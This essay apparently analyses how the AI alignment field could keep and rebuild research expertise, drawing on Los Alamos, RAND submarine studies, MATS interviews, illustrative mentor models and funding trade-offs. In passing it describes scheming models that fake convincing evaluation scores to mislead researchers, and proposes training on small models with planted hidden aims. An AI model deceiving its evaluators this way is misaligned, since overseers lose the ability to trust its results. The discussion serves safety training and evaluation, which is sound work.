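But Waldinger measured the loss to departments. Science as a whole lost less, because many dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen in 1933 and by 1943 was leading the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. When alignment researchers move between companies, the field keeps their skills, even if their old employer suffers for years.

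Scientists in the 1930s also needed less equipment than many do now. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) reports that scientists who lost specialised equipment in laboratory fires, explosions or floods had a substantial and persistent fall in research output. An alignment researcher's specialised equipment is computing power and access to the newest models. A company can grant or withdraw that access in a day but can't create an experienced researcher that quickly, so lost access is easier to reverse than lost expertise, although research suffers in the meantime either way.

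### Regrowing a submarine design team

In 2005 the US Navy had no new submarine design about to start, for the first time since it began building nuclear submarines. It asked the research organisation RAND what would happen if the designers dispersed. RAND's 2007 study compared keeping a core of designers who weren't needed for current work with letting the teams shrink and rebuilding them later.

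RAND simulated both strategies for a design that would normally take 15 years and 35 million hours of work. The simulation modeled hiring and dismissals as demand changed, and tracked the age and experience of staff. New staff were less productive, and experienced staff lost time to mentoring them. If the team did less work than the plan required, the schedule slipped, and each 1% of delay added 1% to the cost.

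At Electric Boat, one of the two shipyards able to design nuclear submarines, letting the design team shrink added about three years to the 15-year design. Keeping a core of about 800 people avoided the delay and cost about 10% less overall, even after paying people who had no immediate work. At the other yard, in Newport News, the best core was 1,050 people, which saved 36%. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) report in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, a summary of the same research, that the cheapest plan was to start the next design five years early and spread it over 20 years, so that the designers always had real work.

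These figures come from a model that used inputs from the shipyards, which stood to gain from a decision to keep their staff. But RAND also assumed that a yard could find the necessary skills again however small its team became, which may make rebuilding look too easy. About 10% of the technical skills take ten years of work to develop, and a few, such as making a submarine quiet, may not exist outside the industry. RAND wanted the core to include every specialty so that someone could teach the newcomers.

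The RAND study cites earlier research on 11 aircraft programmes that restarted after production had stopped, which took between 10 and 40 months to deliver the first aircraft. RAND expected design skills to take longer to rebuild, because they take longer to mature than production skills, which need three or four years. The closest case in submarines is Britain's Astute class, whose design began in 1992 after a gap of several years. By 2005 the programme was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget. But costs and schedules also grew for the American designs, which didn't follow a gap.

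| Design programme | After a gap? | Growth in design cost | Growth in design schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (US) | No | 42% | 45% |
| Seawolf (US) | No | 212% | 107% |
| Virginia (US) | No | 12% | 12% |
| Astute (UK) | Yes | 112% | 84% |

Astute did worse than two of the three American programmes but better than Seawolf, whose design the US Navy had split between two shipyards. Poor organisation can therefore harm a project more than a gap does, even when the team has never dispersed. Astute is also the only one of the four that followed a gap, which is too few cases to show how much of its trouble the gap caused.

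The cores RAND recommended were fairly small. An earlier RAND study for the British Ministry of Defence estimated that maintaining a nuclear submarine design capability would take at least about 200 people. Some specialties needed only a few, while marine engineering and systems engineering needed around two dozen each. This suggests that the alignment field could preserve its expertise through a long period of automation with a few hundred people, as long as they covered every skill and had real work to do.

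Doing the work itself matters because skill fades even when people switch to something only slightly different. Both American submarine shipyards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their skill at designing new ones, so RAND didn't count those designers as mentors for a new project. In a long automation window, alignment researchers might spend years reviewing AI reports without running a study themselves. If their skill faded as quickly as the designers' did, they would be out of practice when their company needed them to take over the research.

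### Fast build-ups and the experts next door

Los Alamos is also the best-known example of a rapid build-up. It opened in spring 1943 and tested a bomb a little over two years later, in July 1945. If a laboratory could create a new branch of engineering that fast, a few years' warning might seem enough for almost anything.

But the leading experts at Los Alamos were already experts when they arrived. Enrico Fermi had built the first nuclear reactor, George Kistiakowsky was an established authority on explosives, and Bethe was among the world's leading nuclear physicists. Robert Serber brought new arrivals up to date in April 1943 with a short series of lectures, which was enough because they already knew the physics. Many junior staff were in their twenties and learned on the job beside people with decades of experience in neighbouring subjects. The laboratory would not have had a bomb in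 1945 if it had needed to teach undergraduate physics first.

The scientists also got good feedback. Implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives, was a new problem, but they could fire a test charge, look at the result and try again. At the end they could test the whole bomb. The reassigned engineers at Anthropic had similar advantages in the spring of 2026.

Submarine suppliers are a more ordinary example of hiring from nearby fields. Of 32 companies that answered RAND's survey and did significant submarine design work, two thirds thought they could bring their design staff up to full strength within a year. Most thought a new employee would need more than six months to become proficient. These companies made most of their revenue from other products, so they could move people over from similar work.

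Rebuilding can take a year or two when people with most of the skill already work nearby and can see whether they have succeeded. It can take longer when mentors are scarce or replacements are hard to recognise, as in the three-year submarine delay and the German universities' long decline. Alignment has many potential recruits in machine learning, but how quickly they become useful depends on how well their skills fit the work and how many people can teach them the rest.

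### What employers in AI safety reported

Teachers are the main shortage, according to interviews MATS Research held with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They came from AI companies, government bodies, think tanks, nonprofits and other safety organisations. Most worked on technical safety and fewer on governance. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and reports impressions, without counting how many people held each view. MATS also runs a fellowship and raises money for it, so it benefits if readers conclude that fellowships are essential.

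Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people before the quality of supervision falls, so an organisation with money to hire may still be unable to grow. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but limits on headcount. Organisations short of supervisors look for people who can set their own direction from the start.

Employers can't risk hiring mistakes, so the strongest evidence for an applicant is having worked with someone whose judgment they already trust. A degree, an interview or even a publication counts for less. Interviewees complained that every professor describes their students as brilliant, and they wanted mentors known in the field to give each fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

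Three-month fellowship projects were often too short to show who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision, so organisations wanted to watch candidates for longer in realistic conditions. Some also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but leave little time for research. A short trial shows whether someone can work in a particular team, but assessing their independence requires seeing them work without direction.

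Research taste was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. Interviewees also wanted people who could navigate a large company's code and coordinate with other teams. At the leading AI companies, putting a safety method into a released model is a separate job from researching it. The engineers have to reduce one kind of harmful output without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't practise this, and companies usually fill these jobs with their own engineers.

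Automation was raising the standard that newcomers had to meet. Senior engineers got much more from AI tools than juniors because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted code that later needed rewriting. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. At the time they mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, who run experiments quickly on an established line of research. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Demand was also growing for Amplifiers, who manage projects and help other researchers work together.

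When a reader asked how well its similar predictions from 2024 had held up, MATS said it had not checked them formally but had the impression that they had pointed in the right direction. The newer predictions are therefore useful as reports of present shortages but weaker as evidence about 2028. Still, the claim about AI tools fits what later experiments found about people who let AI do their thinking.

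This appears to conflict with The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, from around the start of 2026. According to its introduction, coding agents were beginning to lower the engineering barrier to success in AI research. Both can be true, because a newcomer who once needed a year to learn to run experiments can now run them in weeks, but so can everyone else, and employers look for something more.

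MATS gives no figure for how long its fellows take to become independent, the number premise 4 most depends on. The programme had 446 alumni at the time of Kidd's interview, so it could estimate one by asking each alumnus when they first completed a project in which they chose the research question, worked without close supervision, and produced a result that an experienced outsider judged worthwhile. It would also have to count the alumni who never did so, because an average over the successes alone would make the lag look shorter and the training more reliable than they are.

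### A model with scarce mentors

Scarce mentors make rebuilding a field slower than training one person. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Each senior researcher starts training two people a year, and a quarter of them eventually become seniors. Each senior therefore produces half a new senior for every year of training, after a lag of L years. If S(t) is the number of seniors in year t, then

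```
S(t) = S(t − 1) + ½ × S(t − L)
```

Suppose a company merger, a funding collapse or a premature bet on automation cuts the field from 200 senior researchers to 100 when nobody is in training. The numbers would then change as follows.

```
Year                0      1      2      3      4
Three-year lag    100    100    100    150    200
One-year lag      100    150    225
```

The field needs four years to return to 200 seniors if the lag is three years, and two years if the lag is one. With the three-year lag, no progress is visible for the first three years, however hard the mentors work. A field that kept all 200 seniors and followed the same rules would have 400 by the fourth year, so the damaged field would be back to its old size but half as large as it would have been without the loss.

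The model generously assumes that a senior can supervise six trainees at once, taking on two a year for three years each. The MATS interviewees would probably expect the trainees' quality to suffer. If a senior can supervise only two people at a time, she can start only two every three years. The table shows how long recovery takes under this and other changes, each made separately.

| Assumption | Three-year lag | One-year lag |
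|---|---|---|
| Two new trainees a year per senior | 4 years | 2 years |
| As above, but 10% of seniors leave each year | 6 years | 3 years |
| One new trainee a year per senior | 6 years | 4 years |
| No more than two trainees at a time per senior | 8 years | 2 years |

In the last row, cutting the lag from three years to one makes the recovery four times as fast. Shorter training produces each researcher sooner and also frees the mentor earlier to teach someone else.

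With a three-year lag, the number of seniors grows in the long run by about 30% a year under the first row and 13% under the last. According to the 2025 count, the number of technical safety researchers grew by about 21% a year, which is between the two. The comparison is loose because the count includes juniors and people who gained experience elsewhere, but it suggests that the assumptions are not absurd.

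Recovery also depends on how many people were already in training. If 200 seniors had each been taking on two people a year before the cut, about 100 of those trainees would be due to qualify in the following year. If the remaining seniors could supervise them, the field would be back to 200 within a year, whatever the lag. A plan to start training people later would not protect the field against a sudden loss in this way.

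Kidd took 2033 as a reasonable central estimate for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and thought there was a 20% chance of it by 2028. If the field lost half its senior researchers at the start of 2027, the eight-year recovery would end in 2035, after Kidd's central estimate. The two-year recovery would end in 2029, before the central estimate but after 2028.

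### Whether AI tutors could shorten the lag

An AI tutor could answer the questions that now interrupt mentors, so that each senior could take on more people, or it could help trainees learn faster. In the first version of the model, doubling the trainees per senior from two a year to four shortens recovery from four years to three. Adding more trainees can't shorten it further, because training takes three years. Cutting training time to one year shortens recovery to two. So a tutor that speeds up learning would help more than one that only saves mentors' time.

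An AI tutor could speed up learning by different amounts for the four kinds of expertise. Trainees learning to run experiments can ask it for help at any hour and see whether its advice worked by running the code. The danger, as in the coding experiments, is that they will let the tutor do the whole task. AI agents also already do this work well, so learning it faster removes less of the lag that employers care about.

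A tutor could probably help trainees most in learning how models behave. It could write a hundred variations of a prompt, ask the trainee to predict how a model will respond to each, and then run them. The tutor doesn't need good judgment, because the trainee can check her predictions against the model's actual responses. She could get more practice in a month than in a year of ordinary projects, and repeat the exercise whenever a company released a new model.

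Research taste is harder to teach this way. A tutor can criticise a proposal as often as the trainee likes, but the AI reviewer in the NeurIPS experiment listed many of the right objections without identifying which were fatal. A trainee who relied on such a reviewer might learn to find faults but not to judge how serious they are. Thousands of trainees with the same tutor would also tend to share its preferences.

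An AI tutor could help trainees learn to judge measures by supplying the answers that real work rarely provides. AI agents could train small models with planted aims, mix them with ordinary ones and score the trainee's verdicts. Someone who would otherwise learn the truth about one model every two years could learn it about 20 in a month. That should speed up whatever planted cases can teach, though a tutor from the same company as the suspect model might share its weaknesses.

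A tutor also can't vouch for someone, which is what employers told MATS they most wanted. The lag includes both the time a person takes to learn and the time someone trusted takes to see that they have learned. Employers could shorten the second part by accepting scores on supervised tests in place of a mentor's word, but they would first need evidence that high scorers become good researchers.

### Converting machine-learning researchers

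Machine-learning researchers could move into alignment much as physicists moved into weapons work at Los Alamos. They far outnumber alignment researchers, and many already work at the companies that build the most powerful models, where they have access to those models and colleagues who can vouch for them. A fellowship graduate may take years to get either.

Conversion would change the model a great deal. Suppose each senior supervises two converts at a time for six months, and a quarter of the converts become able to lead alignment work. A field of 100 seniors would grow to 150 after six months and 225 after a year. These numbers are invented too, but they show why the case for training beginners early is weaker if conversion works well, since a company with a year's warning could then rebuild from its own staff.

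Machine learning researchers who switch to alignment need almost no time to learn to run experiments, beyond learning their new team's tools. Those who have trained large language models also know much about how the models behave, though they may have paid more attention to whether a model solved a problem than to how it described its failures. A specialist in image recognition would have more to learn. Because each generation of models behaves differently, someone from a company's current training team might know its newest model better than an alignment researcher who had studied older ones.

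Research taste probably transfers in part to alignment. A good machine-learning researcher can already tell when a result is noise or a baseline is weak. She may lack a sense of which alignment questions matter and which approaches have already failed, but reading and a good mentor could supply much of that within months. An experienced scientist is much more likely to acquire this sense in a year than a recent graduate, who has to learn how research works at the same time.

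When capabilities researchers move into alignment, their ability to judge measures is the skill most doubtful to transfer. A capabilities researcher has good reason to trust a benchmark, because if a model scores well but works badly, its users will eventually complain and she will hear about it. In alignment, a scheming model may produce a convincing score on purpose, and no customer complaint will correct it. She has learned a lot about models that accidentally exploit a test, but little about models that might be trying to mislead her.

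RAND's advice about submarines also applies to alignment research. Skills that other industries use every day are the easiest to rebuild, and skills that nobody else practises are the hardest. A company can hire people who train models, but hardly anyone has spent years telling honest models from deceptive ones. The few who have must already be working on alignment if they are to teach people who move into it from other fields.

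Converting machine-learning researchers to safety work could be easier when a company pauses the training of its strongest models, because some of them would have less to do just as demand for safety work rises. But the senior researchers who would have to teach them would also be at their busiest. If the company had already converted a few dozen researchers in calmer times, they could help teach the rest. Some of them might prefer their old work and go back to it, so the company would need to keep them in practice at safety work.

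A company could measure now how quickly experienced machine-learning researchers learn to do alignment research. It could move 20 of them to its alignment team and test them on arrival, after three months and after six. The tests would cover the four skills separately and include planted flaws and hidden aims. If the researchers matched experienced alignment researchers on all four skills within six months, a company that expected a year's warning could safely postpone much of its training. If they caught up on every skill except judging measures, the company would know not to postpone training in that skill.

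## Which expertise to build, and what else the resources could do

Even urgent training competes with other uses for money and senior researchers' time. How much a funder should spend on it and whether a student should start now are different questions, so the answers can both be right even when they seem to conflict.

### The funder's question and the student's

A funder wants to know what the next million dollars would add to the field, while a student is deciding only about her own career and can learn things about herself that the funder can't. If the field has too many beginners, the funder might reasonably cut a programme from 100 places to 60, but the 60 strongest applicants should still start training.

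A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that about half of the people who start on AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability. Another reader replied that newcomers will use the same systems to improve, and that people don't need five years of research to be useful. A funder who accepts the guess should expect much less research from a typical beginner, and may prefer to support people who are further along. To find out which half she is in, a student could spend a few months on a supervised project and then ask an experienced researcher whether she had added anything to what an AI agent would have done alone. If not, she has lost months instead of years. The post's author, who helps fund capacity-building programmes, has often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university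 students.

Rejection is weaker evidence against a student than she might think. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 programme at MATS, which made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and at the most popular ones reviewers have very little time for each application. Even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Similar programmes also use different criteria, so a person rejected by one may suit another.

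### What AI is likely to take over first

Funders and students should not pay for training in skills that AI is about to supply. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides alignment work into four categories and forecasts the order in which AI will take them over. Africa expects AI to learn a task sooner if its results are easy to check, it is clearly specified, feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful, and it draws on few fields at once.

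| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast, March 2026 | Evidence by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Near-full automation within 6 to 12 months | Agents handled almost all the engineering for two papers, but OpenAI's agents still needed help on many longer tasks |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Later than execution, with agents handling tasks of about a week by mid-2027 | Agents beat experienced people at raising benchmark scores, but experts rejected both papers |
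| Turning vague worries into precise questions | Defining deception exactly enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI help, but no sudden change within 18 months | No direct test |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which threats the field should work on | Last of the four | People at OpenAI still set the priorities |

Africa forecast near-full automation of specified execution between mid-September and March 2027. It had not arrived by mid-September, but the forecast is roughly on course.

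Agents already do open-ended technical work well when a benchmark can score every attempt, but not when they have to decide for themselves whether an approach has failed. Africa's five properties explain this difference better than his categories do. Someone planning a course should therefore ask whether the work can be scored reliably, since a reliable score can make even inventive work easy to automate.

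Africa tentatively expected well-specified mathematics and theory to lag behind experiments on models by 6 to 12 months. He noted that the best model scored 37.5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the increase may come from corrections to the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even so, the lag is hard to see in these scores. But one reason for expecting it was that people struggle to check whether a question has been turned into mathematics correctly, and FrontierMath doesn't test that step because it supplies the problem.

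His projection of METR's time horizons is harder to check. He expected them to reach about 48 hours by October 2026 if they kept doubling every 129 days. METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, so nobody can say whether he was right.

The forecast for precise questions is the hardest to test, because Africa knew of no good benchmark for the skill. He relied partly on the experience of his colleagues, who reported that three of their five research programmes hadn't found the right questions yet. His team works mainly on strategic judgment, which gives him some reason to overestimate how long it will remain human work. He also says the forecast could fail if better ways of checking claims about alignment turn vague questions into well-specified ones, or if AI can acquire research taste through reasoning and search.

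With less need to pay for routine execution, Africa would fund open-ended work and the search for precise questions. He also suggests, with low confidence, hiring many people with good research taste. A student following this advice would treat routine experiments as a way to learn, not as a career. Funders still face the difficulty that trainees may have to do some routine experiments before they can do anything harder.

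### Many beginners or a few experienced people

One large introductory course compared what its applicants had planned in January 2022 with what they did afterwards. Of 342 alumni, 18 were working roughly full-time on AI safety at the start and 123 were doing so later. Of the 105 who joined the field, 85 had already wanted to, and the course mainly helped them get there sooner. The other 20, about 6% of the alumni, had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and they are the clearest sign that the course changed what people did. The course evaluated itself, so these figures are probably generous.

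Fellowships, which come later in a career, report much higher rates. About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security. But if 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships this year stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people. Some fellows work on governance and some take two fellowships, but even if we remove a quarter to account for this, the rest would roughly match the highest estimate of the whole technical field in 2025. Either the field will grow much faster than it has, or many of these people will leave it.

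If there is no safe window, taking on many beginners is a poor use of senior researchers' time, because most beginners will still need supervision when the work becomes urgent. In a long window, the best of them would become good judges, and AI would do most of what the others had learned to do. If AI fully replaced human researchers, nearly all of the spending would be wasted.

Experienced recruits cost more but need less supervision. MATS pays its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month and gives each $8,000 a month for computing, so three months cost $39,000 before housing, travel and staff. Suppose that a place costs $40,000 in all and that one beginner in ten becomes an independent researcher within two years. Suppose also that moving an experienced scientist into alignment costs $200,000 and succeeds half the time. Both routes then cost $400,000 for each independent researcher. But if each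 beginner takes up a fifth of a senior researcher's year and each scientist a tenth, the routes differ greatly in mentoring:

```
beginners:   10 people × 0.2 = 2.0 senior-years per success
scientists:   2 people × 0.1 = 0.2 senior-years per success
```

In this invented example, a funder who compared only the money would miss a tenfold difference in the resource that is hardest to buy.

The evidence on how quickly experienced people adapt is mostly opinion. *AI Safety Is Maturing. Is Its Generalist Talent Pipeline?* reports that several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years or even decades to develop. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that people who build up the field need a lot of tacit knowledge that they can't bring from elsewhere. The two papers may be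 describing different jobs, since someone can manage a budget without knowing which research is promising. Neither paper settles how quickly experienced people can adapt to research jobs.

If experienced people do adapt in months, they are the better choice with no window, because they would be ready in time. They would also suit a long window, when companies will need people who can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. Under full replacement they lose less than beginners, since they have a profession to return to. But a field that recruited only experienced people would depend on other fields to keep training them, and those fields will also be giving AI the work that beginners learn from.

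### Producers of research or critics of it

In 2023 a critic of MATS's curriculum argued that if companies planned to have AI generate alignment research, programmes should focus more on training people to evaluate science very well than on training them to produce it. Trainees would learn to find weaknesses in their own and other people's plans. MATS answered that evaluating and producing research are hard to separate, and that two AI systems that produce research might criticise each other's work. But if both systems are copies of one model, they will tend to miss the same things.

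Critics would be most useful in a long window, when there is plenty of research but not enough reliable judgment of it. If there is no window, a critic could recognise that a model was dangerous and argue against its release, but somebody would still have to devise a fix. If AI fully replaced human researchers, critics and producers would both lose their work. Critics would probably lose theirs later, because a company that wanted to stop checking research done by AI would first need people who could judge whether the checks were still necessary.

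The proposal raises the question of how to teach criticism. One participant in the same 2023 exchange claimed that theoretical researchers would learn more from reading about how complex systems fail than from years of hands-on engineering. Another replied that software engineering lets people run experiments very quickly, "which makes it harder to be wrong". The later experiments on learning with AI favour the reply, because people who ran into errors and fixed them themselves understood the code better. A course for critics should therefore begin much like a course for producers and later spend more time on finding planted flaws and deciding which are fatal.

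Critics also have trouble proving their worth. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, the most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions). Others included a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). So much of a fellowship's value to its fellows lies in evidence they can show to employers. Producers can show their papers, but critics have little to show unless the field begins to credit good criticism, as the 2023 proposal also recommended. Scores on a supervised test with planted flaws could provide some of that evidence.

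### More support for existing seniors

Money can also make current senior researchers more productive, with almost no training lag. If a research manager takes over enough planning and administration from five senior researchers to free 15% of each one's time, the field gains the equivalent of 0.75 of a senior researcher within weeks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a great research manager need not be a great researcher, which widens the pool of candidates for a hard-to-fill job.

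With no safe window, supporting senior researchers probably beats training beginners, since it adds expert hours before the danger date. It also helps in a long window, because the same people would judge the AI's work, and if AI fully replaces researchers, the field has lost little. But the gain is limited. If 100 seniors each recovered 15% of their time, the field would gain the equivalent of 15 seniors once, whereas a good training system adds more every year. Support also can't replace the people who leave.

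### Computing power and tools for automated research

Africa reports that one group at Anthropic was spending millions of dollars more on computing for safety research. MATS has also raised its computing allowance, from $12,000 for the 12-week summer 2026 programme to $8,000 a month in autumn, so a fellow now receives more for computing than for living costs. At the $4 an hour that agents cost in the August experiments, $39,000 would pay for 9,750 hours of agent work.

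The multiplicative model, in which useful output is skill times AI work, gives a way to divide a budget between the two. Suppose a funder has B dollars, spends x on skill and the rest on AI work, and can buy each at a fixed price. Then

```
output is proportional to x × (B − x)
```

which is greatest when x = B/2. The prices make no difference to the split. If AI work becomes ten times cheaper, the funder should still spend half of the budget on it.

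Funders already have some researchers and computing power, and should spend more on whichever is scarcer. A large AI company has enormous computing power but few people who can judge safety research, so it should spend more on people. A university group with good researchers and little computing power should spend more on computing. A training programme can't double its mentors in a month however much it pays, so a sudden donation may do more good at first if it is spent on computing.

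Computing also hedges against the case in which training is least useful. If AI comes to judge its own research reliably, human skill drops out of the formula and all of the money should go to AI work. If there is no safe window, extra computing helps with the well-defined parts of the job, but people won't be able to trust the AI with the rest.

### People who run organisations and shape policy

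Kairos, which runs a remote research mentoring programme and supports university groups, and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, argued in April 2026 that the field had been training the wrong mix of people. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* puts the number of research fellows this year at 2,000 to 2,500, across more than 20 programmes, and the number of fellows training for all other roles at about 300, across seven. It estimates that dedicated programmes for people who build up the field lead to only 5 to 10 hires a year. Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications, of which zero to five meet the basic requirements.

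Kairos and Constellation also believe that the field now has more good ideas than organisations and governments can carry out, and that extra researchers therefore bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%. They add that AI might automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work.

The fellowship figures are weaker evidence than they look. The research total is extrapolated from data up to late 2024, and it includes remote programmes as well as full-time ones. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few thousand people do research and a few hundred do other work, a ratio of roughly ten to one, so the fellowships, at seven or eight to one, favour research slightly less than the jobs do. The hiring results are better evidence, although Kairos and Constellation draw on their own experience and on organisations they don't name, and they published the argument alongside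 a new programme of 15 to 30 places for generalists.

A vacancy also isn't necessarily more valuable because it is harder to fill, and Kairos and Constellation say they are not making a strong claim about which people have more impact. Employers may be searching too narrowly. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected to its claim that experienced field-builders hardly exist outside the AI safety community, arguing that environmental, labour and civil-rights movements have employed such people for decades.

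If only the best tenth of researchers add much, a funder would like to train only them, but she can't identify them beforehand. Suppose that admission scores and later performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. If a programme admits the top 10% of applicants by score, only about 32% of those admitted will be among the top 10% in later performance. If it admits the top half, it will include about 84% of that top tenth, along with many people who don't stay in research. Broad, cheap early training is therefore a reasonable way to find exceptional people, even if the typical trainee adds little. The expensive later training should wait until the early results are available.

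Organisers and policy specialists remain fairly valuable in all three cases. If there is no safe window, they could help win a slowdown, which would make every researcher's time worth more. In a long window, companies and governments would need procedures for acting on reviewers' verdicts. Under full replacement, someone would still have to persuade the leading companies to use the AI's safety research before building something more dangerous. A programme's next place may therefore well do more good if it goes to a capable organiser than to an average junior researcher. MATS seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

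Grantmakers are another bottleneck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that they leave promising projects unfunded for lack of time. A bigger training budget would give them more to assess.

The same review finds a specific shortage in computer security. Nearly half of the vacancies at AI companies on one specialist job board listed security skills, yet few programmes teach them. For research in general, it concludes that new programmes would still be valuable if they recruited more experienced people or filled particular gaps. It also lists questions with no published answer, including how many people work full-time on AI safety in 2026, what governance organisations and most foundations need, whether the field has enough leaders and founders, and how AI's growing hacking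 ability will change demand for security specialists. Its author had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on writing by staff at MATS and Coefficient Giving.

The best defence of the review is that employers and training programmes both report a shortage of senior people, though training programmes have an interest in reporting any shortage. But nobody has collected the figures a funder would need to compare one more research place with one more place for an organiser. Until then, a funder has good reason not to put everything into either.

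### When trainees go on to make AI more capable

Some people who train for safety end up improving the models that worry them, but early evidence suggests that few do. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) found that 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. The last figure seems to represent one person in a sample of about 70. Two more people gave the same answer too late to be included in the statistics. Of these three, two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety.

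Later counts are higher. One person reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships and estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a representative of MATS reported that its alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, a leakage rate of about 11%. The three figures use different definitions and cover different people, so they don't show that leakage is rising. Nobody has sorted alumni by role and employer with one consistent method.

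To see what a leakage rate does to a programme's value, let c be the fraction of its alumni who go into capabilities work, and assume for simplicity that all the others go into safety. Let h be the harm that one capabilities researcher does, measured against the good that one safety researcher does. The net value per 100 alumni, in units of one safety researcher, is

```
100 × [(1 − c) − h × c]
```

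| Leakage rate | h = 0.1 | h = 1 | h = 10 | Value of h at which the programme does no good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97 | 94 | 67 | 32 |
| 11% | 88 | 78 | −22 | 8 |
| 50% | 45 | 0 | −450 | 1 |

In 2023 MATS judged one more typical safety scholar to be worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers were not working on anything dangerous and partly because safety had more easy problems left. This puts h between 0.1 and 0.2, where even 11% leakage reduces the programme's benefit only slightly. In its later comment, MATS suggested that one safety researcher may balance about 100 capabilities researchers, though it said ten was also a reasonable figure. MATS has an obvious interest in a low h. A sceptic could answer that its alumni are not typical, and that those who train a leading company's largest models could do far more harm than an average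 researcher. The table shows that, at the leakage rates reported so far, h would have to be 8 or more for the sceptic to be right.

The formula also assumes that nobody would have entered capabilities work without the programme. MATS believed that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since they were typically graduate students in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. If 30 of 100 such students would have gone into capabilities without the fellowship and 11 do so after it, the programme has reduced the number working on capabilities by 19, but the formula would wrongly count the 11 against it. MATS also deliberately paid less than an industry internship and required applicants to know the basics of AI safety, which should put off people who mainly want a job in AI.

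Another defence starts from the small size of the safety field. A commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers, 1,000 safety researchers and a programme that sends 500 people into each group, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. A better ratio doesn't by itself show that the world is safer, because the extra capabilities researchers may bring the danger date forward. If progress is proportional to headcount and the danger date is three years away, 5% more capabilities researchers would bring it forward by about 1.7 months. Safety research before that date would still rise from 3,000 researcher-years to about 4,290, or 43%. Leakage of 50% would be tolerable on these assumptions, but one of them is that the harm is spread evenly across the alumni.

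The harm may instead come from a few people. One critic of capacity building observed that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get people to take existential risk seriously. If those companies count against the efforts, the critic thinks their net effect has probably been strongly negative. The post's author replied that the efforts also produced the movement that now works on catastrophic risk, and that without them the world would face the same risks less prepared. She also expects any future effect on the speed of AI to be much smaller, because so much money and talent is going into AI anyway. That seems right for an ordinary fellowship. It would not reassure a funder whose programme might produce the founder of another leading AI company, because an average leakage rate doesn't capture how much harm one such person could do.

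Another participant in that discussion would judge each programme by where it sends people. On this view, programmes do harm when they mostly place people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and do good when they place people where the incentives favour helping others understand the situation accurately. This criterion is difficult to apply to alignment training because the people who could act on a dangerous model in an emergency would have to work at the companies that build it. A fellowship that sent nobody there would have less leakage but would contribute little to the no-window case. One that does send people there could ask them after one year, and again after three, which team they work on and what their work changed.
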